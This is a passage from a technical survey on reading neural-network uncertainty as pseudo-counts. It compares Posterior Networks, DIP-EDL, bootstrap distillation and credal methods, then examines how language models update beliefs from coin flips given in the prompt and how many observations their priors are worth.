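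The Natural Posterior Network (2021) applies the idea to other kinds of label. Yoon and Kim describe it as an extension to the whole exponential family in *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024). For each input, the network predicts the average of an imagined sample. The sample's size is the density of the input's representation multiplied by a fixed certainty budget. The conjugate update then combines the sample with the prior. If the network predicted an average of 3.75 calls per hour and a size of four hours, the switchboard manager's Gamma(6, 3) would become Gamma(21, 7), just as it did after four real hours. Someone has to choose the budget, though, and a typical count won't grow with the training set unless the budget does.

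### Counts per meter and per centimeter

Suppose 1,000 training points lie evenly along a line one meter long, and each input's pseudo-observation count is 1,000 times the probability density there. In meters, the density is 1 everywhere on the line, so each input gets 1,000 pseudo-observations. In centimeters, the density is 0.01, so each input gets only 10, even though the points are the same.

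The product n·p(x) is a number of points per unit of length, so we have to multiply it by a length to get a number of points. A ten-centimeter window around x contains 100 points whether we calculate in meters (1,000 × 0.1) or centimeters (10 × 10). In more dimensions the window has a volume v, and the expected count is n·p(x)·v. A formula without v implicitly sets it to 1 in whatever units the representation has.

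v determines which examples we treat as tosses of the same coin. Widening the window includes more tosses but mixes different coins.

The choice of units affects the density far more in high dimensions. Making every coordinate 1% larger divides the density by 1.06 in six dimensions and by about 580 in 640 dimensions. The experiments below include representations of both sizes.

### How a Posterior Network sets its scale

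A Posterior Network has no fixed unit of length, because it learns the encoder and the densities together. To make training more stable, Charpentier and colleagues follow the encoder with a batch normalization layer, which rescales each coordinate to a standard spread. When they trained the flows separately on a dataset of motor measurements, accuracy was 98% with this layer and 15% without it. The layer also ties the unit of length to the overall spread of the training data. But the encoder can still squeeze each class into a smaller region, which raises the density and therefore the counts.

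The loss rewards this squeezing. It has the form that leads to a fixed total, and its penalty weight is 0.00001, so the best total for a training image is about τ = 100,000 however many images there are. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. In six dimensions, an encoder that packs a class evenly into a cube with sides of 0.61 gives each image 100,000 pseudo-observations. With 10,000 images per class, a cube with sides of 0.68 would give the same count. The network can stay within its budget in both cases, spreading the class over a larger cube when there is more data.

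Charpentier and colleagues show that the prediction converges to the true class probabilities as the training set grows, but for this they assume a fixed encoder, which would prevent the squeezing.

### Density as a dimmer

Yoon and Kim use density to weaken the output of a trained classifier. They drop the added 1 and take the exponential of each class's score as its concentration parameter. After training, they fit a normal distribution to the representations of each class. The log density of a new input then gives a familiarity value s, which runs from 0 at the lowest log density in the training set to 1 at the highest. The final parameters are

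αₖ = exp(s × score of class k)

With scores of (5, 0, 0), an input with s = 1 gets (148, 1, 1), one with s = 0.5 gets (12, 1, 1), and one with s = 0 gets (1, 1, 1).

Changing the units shifts every log density by the same amount, so s stays the same. But s also doesn't depend on the number of training examples, so a training set ten times larger, with the same scores and the same extremes, would give the same counts. The total count can even rise as an input becomes less familiar. For example, scores of (0.5, −2, −2) give a total of 1.9 at s = 1 and 3 at s = 0.

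Yoon and Kim interpret their output as a posterior whose prior is Dir(0, …, 0), the counterpart of Haldane's baseline. With that prior, an input infinitely far from the training data counts as having one observation of each class.

### Estimating the number of neighbors

Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, replace the fixed τ with an estimate of the local amount of data. They reason that a small region around x should contain about n·p(x) training examples, of which a share p(k|x) belongs to class k. Their method, DIP-EDL, therefore uses

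αₖ = prior parameter of class k + n · p(x) · p(k|x)

By Bayes' rule, n·p(x)·p(k|x) equals Nₖ·p(x|k), so with perfect estimates DIP-EDL gives the same counts as a Posterior Network for the same representation. But DIP-EDL gets p(k|x) from an ordinary classifier and the density p(x) from a separately trained model, so the evidential loss can't raise the counts by reshaping the encoder. The classifier can also be something other than a neural network, such as a random forest.

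Carlotti and colleagues prove that if both estimates converge to the truth, the predicted Dirichlet concentrates on the true class probabilities. The prior's share of the mean vanishes as n grows, and with a prior total of S₀ the variance of each class probability is approximately

p(k|x)(1 − p(k|x)) / (S₀ + n·p(x) + 1)

which goes to zero wherever there is any density. A fixed total can't do this. But the theorem holds equally well if we multiply all the counts by a thousand or divide them by a thousand, so it doesn't determine v.

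It also doesn't show that the Dirichlet's width matches the classifier's actual error. Suppose the inputs have ten dimensions and we know only that the class probabilities change at a limited rate. By a standard result in statistics, the best guaranteed squared error falls as n^(−1/6), where n is the number of training examples. With 64 times as much data, that error halves, while the Dirichlet's variance falls 64-fold.

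### What standardizing does to the count

Carlotti and colleagues have to rescale the density because the log density of an image can be below −1,000, and its exponential is then too small for a computer to store. They subtract the average log density of the training images and divide by the standard deviation before taking the exponential. An image with an average log density then has a rescaled density of 1 and a count of n.

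Training on CIFAR-10 used 40,000 images, so a typical photograph gets 40,000 pseudo-observations, as if every training image were a copy of it. A photograph one standard deviation above the average gets about 109,000, and a photograph ten standard deviations below it gets about two.

Standardizing removes the dependence on units, but it also weakens the connection between the count and the number of nearby examples. Suppose a classifier has 20,000 training images of vehicles, and someone adds 20,000 images of animals with a similar spread of log densities. For a vehicle, n doubles and p(x) halves, so n·p(x) stays the same, as it should, because the number of vehicles hasn't changed. But halving all the densities leaves the standardized values unchanged, so the computed count doubles.

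The count is also no longer proportional to the density. If the log densities have a standard deviation of 10, an input in a region twice as dense gets only 7% more pseudo-observations.

In one of their experiments, the absolute size of the counts mattered little for detecting unfamiliar images. They multiplied all the counts by factors from 0.1 to 10. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy and the detection scores stayed the same, and only the predicted probabilities changed. As the counts rose a hundredfold, the *Brier score* on familiar images, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the label, improved from 0.115 to 0.092. For unfamiliar photographs from CIFAR-100, they took equal probabilities for all classes as the ideal, and the squared distance from that ideal rose from 0.21 to 0.42.

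The paper describes the stable results as robustness, which is fair for detection. But these scores favor large counts for familiar images and small counts for unfamiliar ones, so they can't be used to determine the number of relevant examples.

### When an unfamiliar input looks familiar

An encoder trained to separate classes can discard information that doesn't help with that task. An unfamiliar input may then get features similar to those of familiar inputs, and therefore a high count, even if the density estimate is perfect. Any continuous encoder that reduces a CIFAR-10 photograph's 3,072 pixel values to 640 features must give some different images the same features. Whether these include realistic unfamiliar images depends on the encoder. Charpentier and colleagues tried four encoders on CIFAR-10 and measured how well the total count separated its photographs from images of house numbers.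 The area under the precision–recall curve ranged from 58% to 78%.

Yoon and Kim try to preserve distances with *spectral normalization*, which limits how far apart the encoder can move two similar inputs. This prevents meaningless changes in an image from having a large effect on its features. But an encoder that maps every input to one point also satisfies the limit, so different inputs can still get the same features. Their theorem about distances between the inputs themselves also requires an encoder made of residual blocks, which add a correction to their input instead of replacing it. The networks in their experiments, VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 and a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, don't have such blocks.

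Estimating the density of the raw pixels avoids the encoder. Charpentier and colleagues decided against it because it takes a lot of computation and because earlier such density models had failed to distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers. Carlotti and colleagues succeeded with it for handwritten digits but used encoder features for CIFAR-10, where the density of unfamiliar photographs often remained high enough to support confident predictions.

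Shen and colleagues found that density models may perform poorly even with a moderate number of dimensions. In their tests, Posterior Networks and Natural Posterior Networks had no clear advantage over belief matching, which does not use a density model.

### Counting by retraining

Shen and colleagues propose a different way to connect the count to the data. They draw random subsets of the training set without replacement and train an ordinary classifier on each. They then train one more network to output, for each training input, the Dirichlet that best fits the classifiers' predictions. They call this *bootstrap distillation*, where distillation means training one model to reproduce the outputs of others.

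A coin example shows why the resulting count can follow the amount of data. Suppose someone records 100 tosses with 30 heads and repeatedly draws a random half of them. The proportion of heads in these halves has a standard deviation of about 0.046, and the Beta distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has a total count of about 100. With 300 heads in 1,000 tosses, the total would be about 1,000. The classifiers determine how much one example affects the prediction for another, so no one has to choose a unit of length.

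However, the scale depends on the size of the subsets. Subsets containing 80% of the 100 tosses overlap more and vary less, so the total would be about 400. With 90%, it would be about 900.

In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the distilled network's epistemic uncertainty did fall as the training set grew. They also tested how well networks detected unfamiliar images, using four sets of such images each for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Bootstrap distillation and an earlier method that distills an ordinary ensemble did better than the direct and density-based networks, especially on CIFAR-100.

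The main drawback is the computation needed to train many classifiers, although the final network needs only one pass per input. The distillation loss also uses only training inputs, so if the classifiers disagree about unfamiliar inputs, the final network has to extrapolate to that disagreement.

### Sets of predictions

In *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025) describe the counts of a Posterior Network as learned weights that behave algebraically like observed counts. They add that reading a concentration parameter as a calibrated measure of uncertainty needs separate justification. Their own methods represent uncertainty with sets of predictions.

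The first method trains three Posterior Networks with different activation functions and forms a *credal set*, which contains every mixture of their predicted probabilities. It then returns the smallest group of labels that has at least, say, 95% probability under every member of the set. The spread of the set measures epistemic uncertainty. Each network's count affects this spread only through that network's average prediction. If the three networks returned Beta(3, 7), Beta(30, 70) and Beta(300, 700), the set would contain only the prediction 0.3, and the measured epistemic uncertainty would be zero.

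The second method needs only one network when in use. It lets each predicted probability grow by any factor between 1 and 1 + d and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With two equally likely classes and d = 1, the first class can have any probability from 1/3 to 2/3.

Caprio and colleagues show why we can't set d from the count by, for example, choosing the smallest d whose set contains 90% of the predicted Dirichlet. As n grows, Dir(n, n, 1) narrows to the single point (½, ½, 0), but the tiny probability of the third class remains uncertain relative to its own size, so d has to stay large. Because the same d applies to every class, the set allows the first class a probability of about 0.9 even with an unlimited count.

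They instead choose d by comparing the set with the predictions of a larger reference model, such as the three-network version, on inputs reserved for this purpose, so the width no longer depends on the network's own count.

Their experiments used only MNIST and measured how often a wrong prediction had higher epistemic uncertainty than a correct one. The three-network set scored 94.7% and the single-network set 94.5%, compared with 92.6% for the mutual information of a single Posterior Network's Dirichlet. Disagreement among three ordinary softmax networks, which use no pseudo-counts, scored 95.7%.

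Adding noise to the digits reduced the accuracy of the three-network set to 48%, while a comparable Bayesian method still reached 90%. The set's uncertainty scores still separated noisy digits from clean ones well.

### Comparisons with ensembles

Carlotti and colleagues provide the broadest recent comparison, and the table shows their results for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The detection columns show how often an unfamiliar image got a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one. The last column shows the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and equal probabilities on images of house numbers.

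| Method | Accuracy | Detecting CIFAR-100 | Detecting house numbers | Distance from equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original evidential classifier | 75.4% | 75.9% | 75.2% | 0.05 |
| Re-EDL | 89.4% | 86.0% | 91.0% | 0.63 |
| Posterior Network | 81.7% | 76.9% | 77.6% | 0.47 |
| Density-aware method of Yoon and Kim | 88.8% | 83.2% | 86.1% | 0.38 |
| Dropout | 95.3% | 88.3% | 88.0% | 0.61 |
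| Ensemble of five networks | 96.1% | 90.7% | 96.3% | 0.42 |
| DIP-EDL | 95.0% | 90.0% | 96.6% | 0.11 |

DIP-EDL detects unfamiliar images about as well as the ensemble, with one network instead of five. Its predictions for house numbers are much closer to equal probabilities than the ensemble's. The original evidential classifier's predictions are closer still, but it separates familiar from unfamiliar images poorly. Its accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so unstable training probably explains some of its weakness.

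The comparison isn't equally fair to every method, because the original classifier, dropout and the ensemble used the same type of network as DIP-EDL, while Re-EDL, the Posterior Network and the density-aware method used their own. This may explain why results differ so much between papers. In 2020, Charpentier and colleagues found that their Posterior Network was far better than dropout at recognizing house numbers when both used VGG-16. In the 2026 comparison, dropout did better than the Posterior Network, but it ran on a stronger network.

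DIP-EDL's detection also comes entirely from its density estimate. The score on house numbers stayed at 97% when Carlotti and colleagues removed the classifier, but fell to 50%, the same as guessing, when they removed the density. Someone who only wanted to detect unfamiliar images could use the density without a Dirichlet. The pseudo-counts add a rule for moving the predicted probabilities toward the prior when the density is low.

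That rule worsens predictions on familiar images. DIP-EDL's Brier score was 0.098 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.083 for the same network without the density and 0.059 for the ensemble.

On MNIST, where the density model used raw pixels, DIP-EDL detected Japanese characters 99.97% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the density-aware method and 98.3% for the ensemble. In a harder test on telescope data, the networks learned to distinguish galaxies from quasars by their spectra and then had to recognize stars as unfamiliar. DIP-EDL and the ensemble both classified with 89% accuracy, but the ensemble detected stars better, at 74% compared with 68%. The Posterior Network scored 53% and the original evidential classifier 49%, both close to chance. Carlotti and colleagues attribute the modest results partly to the small amount of useful training data, which limits how well anyone can estimate a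 density.

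## Can a language model's uncertainty be read as a number of observations?

A language model is also a classifier, whose classes are the tens of thousands of *tokens* (words and pieces of words) in its vocabulary. At each step it gives every token a score, called a *logit*, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Some researchers take evidence counts directly from the logits. Others infer a count from how far a prediction moves when new data appear in the prompt.

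### Logits as evidence

Ma, Chen and colleagues proposed the logit approach in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (2025). When they asked LLaMA-2 to name an American president, its most likely first token had a probability of only 0.377, because many names would have been correct. A low probability can therefore mean that a model has several good answers or that it has none.

To recover the difference, they take the K largest logits as the parameters αₖ of a Dirichlet, with sum α₀, and calculate two uncertainties:

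- aleatoric: −Σ (αₖ/α₀) [ψ(αₖ + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1)]
- epistemic: K / Σ (αₖ + 1)

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm for large values. The aleatoric formula gives the average entropy of probability distributions drawn from the Dirichlet, with the logits as its concentration parameters. The epistemic formula is vacuity, with the logits instead used as evidence and the usual 1 added to each. The method needs no retraining or repeated sampling.

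In one test, models labeled the emotion in a tweet and could add a second label only when epistemic uncertainty was low. Wrong second labels lost points. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 scored 86.2%, compared with 74.9% when softmax entropy was used instead. In another test, on the question set TruthfulQA, the method ranked correct answers above incorrect ones 70% to 80% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 64% to 73% for entropy.

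*Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) extends the idea to models whose logits are private. It uses a second model to reproduce their answers and treats the second model's logits as evidence, so the counts come from a different network than the one that produced the answer.

### A constant that the loss ignores

Adding the same number to every logit of a softmax classifier, such as a language model, changes neither the probabilities nor the usual training loss. Ma and colleagues give the example of logits (20, 18) and (30, 28), which both produce probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. But if we read the logits as evidence, the first pair totals 38 and the second 58. If we instead exponentiate the logits to get counts, as Malinin and Gales did, adding 10 to each logit multiplies every count by about 22,000.

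Using raw logits as Dirichlet parameters also gives the wrong prediction. With logits of 20 and 18, the Dirichlet mean for the first token is 0.53, while the model's probability is 0.88. Exponentiating the logits corrects the mean but makes the total count far more sensitive to the arbitrary constant that can be added to every logit.

Ma and colleagues reply that training does constrain the size of the logits. They split the training loss into an evidential loss and a remainder that penalizes large logits. The algebra is correct, but the two parts still add up to the original loss, which is the same for both pairs. A shift that raises one part lowers the other by the same amount. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the token's predicted probability, minus 1 for the correct token. These slopes sum to zero, so the loss never pushes all the logits up or down together.

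The overall level of the logits then depends on the starting weights, the optimizer and the parameters that tokens share. This level may well be higher for familiar text, which would explain the good test results, but it doesn't let us convert a logit into a number of training examples.

### From one update to a count

Predictions don't depend on the arbitrary constant. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of m, sees one more flip and then gives heads a probability of m′. Let x be 1 if the flip was heads and 0 if it was tails. Winkler's formula for hypothetical samples, applied to a sample of one, then gives the number of flips that the belief behind m was worth:

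n0 = (x − m′)/(m′ − m)

A move from 0.5 to 0.6 after one head implies n0 = 0.4/0.1 = 4, which is right for Beta(2, 2).

The formula also works for priors that aren't Betas. If θ has mean m and variance v, Bayes' rule gives m′ = m + v/m after a head, and the formula then returns m(1 − m)/v − 1, which is the total count of the Beta with the same mean and variance. So we can tell how uncertain an exact Bayesian is about θ from a single update, provided the coin's bias doesn't change.

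When the count is large, a small error in the model's probability changes it a great deal. If the probability of heads rises from 0.50 to 0.51 after a head, the implied count is 49 flips, but if it rises to 0.505, the count is 99. The count can also be negative. If the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.4 after a head, n0 = −6, which matches drawing without replacement from six cards, three of them marked heads.

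### Counting video-game frames

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) had already used the same inversion for a different purpose. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, and a bonus for rarely visited situations encourages it to explore. But in a video game the same screen almost never recurs exactly, so nearly every real count of visits is zero.

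They trained a *density model*, which assigns a probability to each screen. Let ρ be a screen's probability just before the model trains on it and ρ′ its probability just after. They looked for a pseudo-count N for the screen and a total n that satisfy

ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1)

The solution is n = (1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ), the coin formula with x = 1, and N = nρ. If a screen's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.002, the total n is 998 and N is about 1, so the screen counts as having appeared about once. When the density model is a Dirichlet, the method recovers the Dirichlet's ordinary pseudo-counts.

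In the game Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, the pseudo-count for reaching the top of the screen was almost zero at the first crossing. It then grew roughly in line with the actual count, though it was only a fraction of that count. The bonus still worked well. In Montezuma's Revenge, where most earlier programs scored close to zero, the program learned to get through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms.

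The total count depends on how fast the density model learns. Suppose each new screen moves the probabilities a fraction r of the way toward it, so that ρ′ = ρ + r(1 − ρ). The formula then gives a total of n = 1/r − 1. This matches the true number of screens if r is 1/(t + 1) after t screens, but if r is always 0.01, the total stays at 99 however many screens the model sees. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) notes that the theory needs a learning rate that falls over time.

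### Coin flips in the prompt

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models update like a Beta distribution, by comparing the probabilities that small open models gave to "heads" and "tails" as the next word. Without any example flips, every model gave heads a higher probability than tails. Models without instruction training gave heads roughly 60% to 80% even when the prompt stated a different bias. Including example flips in the prompt worked better than stating the bias. Three flips brought the predictions noticeably closer to the true bias, but even with a hundred, the predictions did not fully match it.

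They then showed the models 100 flips in which the probability of heads was 0.75 for the first half and 0.25 for the second. The ordinary Beta rule matched the general shape of the predictions but reacted too slowly to the change. A better fit came from multiplying both parameters by a discount γ before adding each new flip. With a discount, the total count stops growing and settles at 1/(1 − γ):

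| Model | Best-fitting γ | Long-run total count |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 |

Gupta and colleagues call the discount slight and attribute most of the deviation from Bayes' rule to poor priors. That is hard to reconcile with totals between 1 and 11 after a hundred flips. Some discounting was sensible because the coin did change. The same models might discount less with a steady coin.

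Results with coins of fixed bias are mixed. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) compared two Qwen2.5 models with a Bayesian who starts from Jeffreys's prior. After 256 flips, the average divergence was 0.020 bits for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger. An error of 0.020 bits is equivalent to giving a fair coin a 58% chance of heads. That is close enough for many purposes, but the 8-point gap is almost three times the sampling error of 256 flips, so the result doesn't show that the models gave the flips their full weight. The order of the flips also affected the predictions. Resetting the position numbers that mark where each example stands reduced this variation about 21-fold.

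*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) gave seven models up to 100 coin flips, one per conversation turn. The smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to ½, while the larger models' predictions often moved too far toward 0 or 1. A strong prior could explain the smaller models' predictions, but no symmetric Beta prior can explain those of the larger models, because predictions from such a prior always lie between ½ and the observed proportion.

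### What 64 flips are worth

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured counts more directly. They showed a model a record of flips, or only a summary such as "27 heads and 37 tails", and then added sixteen new flips. Across many such prompts, they fitted

prediction = c + a × (old proportion of heads) + b × (new proportion of heads)

and defined the weight of the old evidence as 16a/b. For a Bayesian with a Beta prior, a and b are in the ratio of the old flips to the new ones, so 64 old flips have a weight of 64. If a model compresses all its probabilities toward ½, a and b shrink together and the weight stays the same.

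They asked for the belief in two ways, as the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses and as the probability of heads on the next toss. The table gives the weight of 64 flips in four of their nine open models:

| Model | Record, expected heads | Summary, expected heads | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
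| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

All four columns should read 64, and larger models came no closer to that than smaller ones. The layout also affected the result. When Li and colleagues read the probability of the next flip directly from Qwen3.8-27B, a record of 64 flips was worth 21 if the new flips began on a separate line and 111 if they continued the same line. With no evidence in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's prior was worth 887 flips when the model stated an expected number of heads, but only 14 when it continued the sequence.

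The weights were almost right when models reasoned in writing before answering. Three models then weighted 64 flips as 58 to 67, whether the prompt contained the record or the summary. They listed the old counts in their reasoning, added the new ones and divided. When a model miscounted, its answer usually followed the wrong total. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon gave both forms a weight of 58 to 64 with reasoning switched off, and Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning can't be switched off, gave both 66. GPT-6 Sol, without reasoning, gave the record 67 to 72 but the summary only 39 to 49.

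Li and colleagues conclude that the open models re-estimate the answer from the text each time rather than storing a count. In one test, they took the difference between Llama-3.1-8B's internal activations after 64 flips and after 8, and added it to the activations for a short record. The short record was still worth only 3 to 5 flips, compared with 17 for the long one.

However, Chlon and colleagues recovered the numbers of flips and heads from the same model's activations almost perfectly. This is weaker evidence of a stored count than it seems, because the number of flips is nearly the same thing as the position in the text. They recovered the proportion of heads much less accurately.

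### When the implied count changes

The implied count of a Beta belief should rise by exactly one with each flip. If the first head moves the prediction from 0.5 to 0.6, a second head should move it to 0.667, which implies a count of five. If the count levels off, the predictor is discounting old flips, which is the right thing to do if the coin might change.

Irregular changes can also be consistent with Bayes' rule if the prior isn't a Beta, as with the coin spun on its edge.

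Under any prior about a fixed coin, a head and a tail must imply the same count. Suppose a model at 0.5 would move to 0.6 after a head but only to 0.45 after a tail. The implied counts are 4 and 9, and the average of the two new predictions is 0.525. No prior fits these updates, because a Bayesian who expected to move to 0.525 on average would already predict 0.525. Statisticians call this absence of foreseeable drift the *martingale property*. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) found that language models satisfied it over short sequences but drifted over longer ones. An implied count still describes how far a drifting model moves after one flip, but it isn't the size of any prior.

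The count can also depend on the amount of new evidence. For Qwen3.8-27B, a record of 64 flips counted as 15 when Li and colleagues added 8 new flips, 21 when they added 16, and 27 when they added 32.

### Asking a model for a prior

A statistician can also ask a language model for a prior, as she would ask an expert. In *LLM-Prior* (2025), a model chose Beta(1, 1) for a coin it had no information about, Beta(5, 5) when the coin was described as fair with the words "quite confident", and Beta(18, 2) when it was described as strongly favoring heads with the words "very certain". If a Beta(a, b) prior counts as a + b flips, these priors are worth 2, 10 and 20 flips. Beta(5, 5) seems too weak for "quite confident", since it gives less than even odds that the probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6.

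On real problems, language models are more often too confident than not confident enough. Riegler and Hellton (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, asked models for moderately and weakly informative priors, and many of the moderate ones were too narrow and agreed poorly with the data. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked for 95% intervals for population statistics and found that they contained the true value far too rarely. More reasoning effort did not consistently help.

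A stated prior can still be useful. *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?* (2025) used priors from language models to analyze adverse events in clinical trials. With 80% of the data, these priors performed at least as well as a conventional prior based on earlier studies did with all the data. The reduction in data is relative to the conventional prior, so it isn't an effective sample size for the model's prior alone.

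Survey researchers have compared models with real samples. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) looks for how many simulated answers one can use before the confidence interval becomes too narrow to cover the real population's average. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) reports how many randomly chosen people a model's estimate can replace. On older surveys, five open models were worth 6 to 8 respondents, GPT-6 Astra was worth 21, and Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 23. Assuming that every answer is equally popular was worth 4. On 21 questions from the widely cited General Social Survey, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents, possibly because it had memorized the published results.
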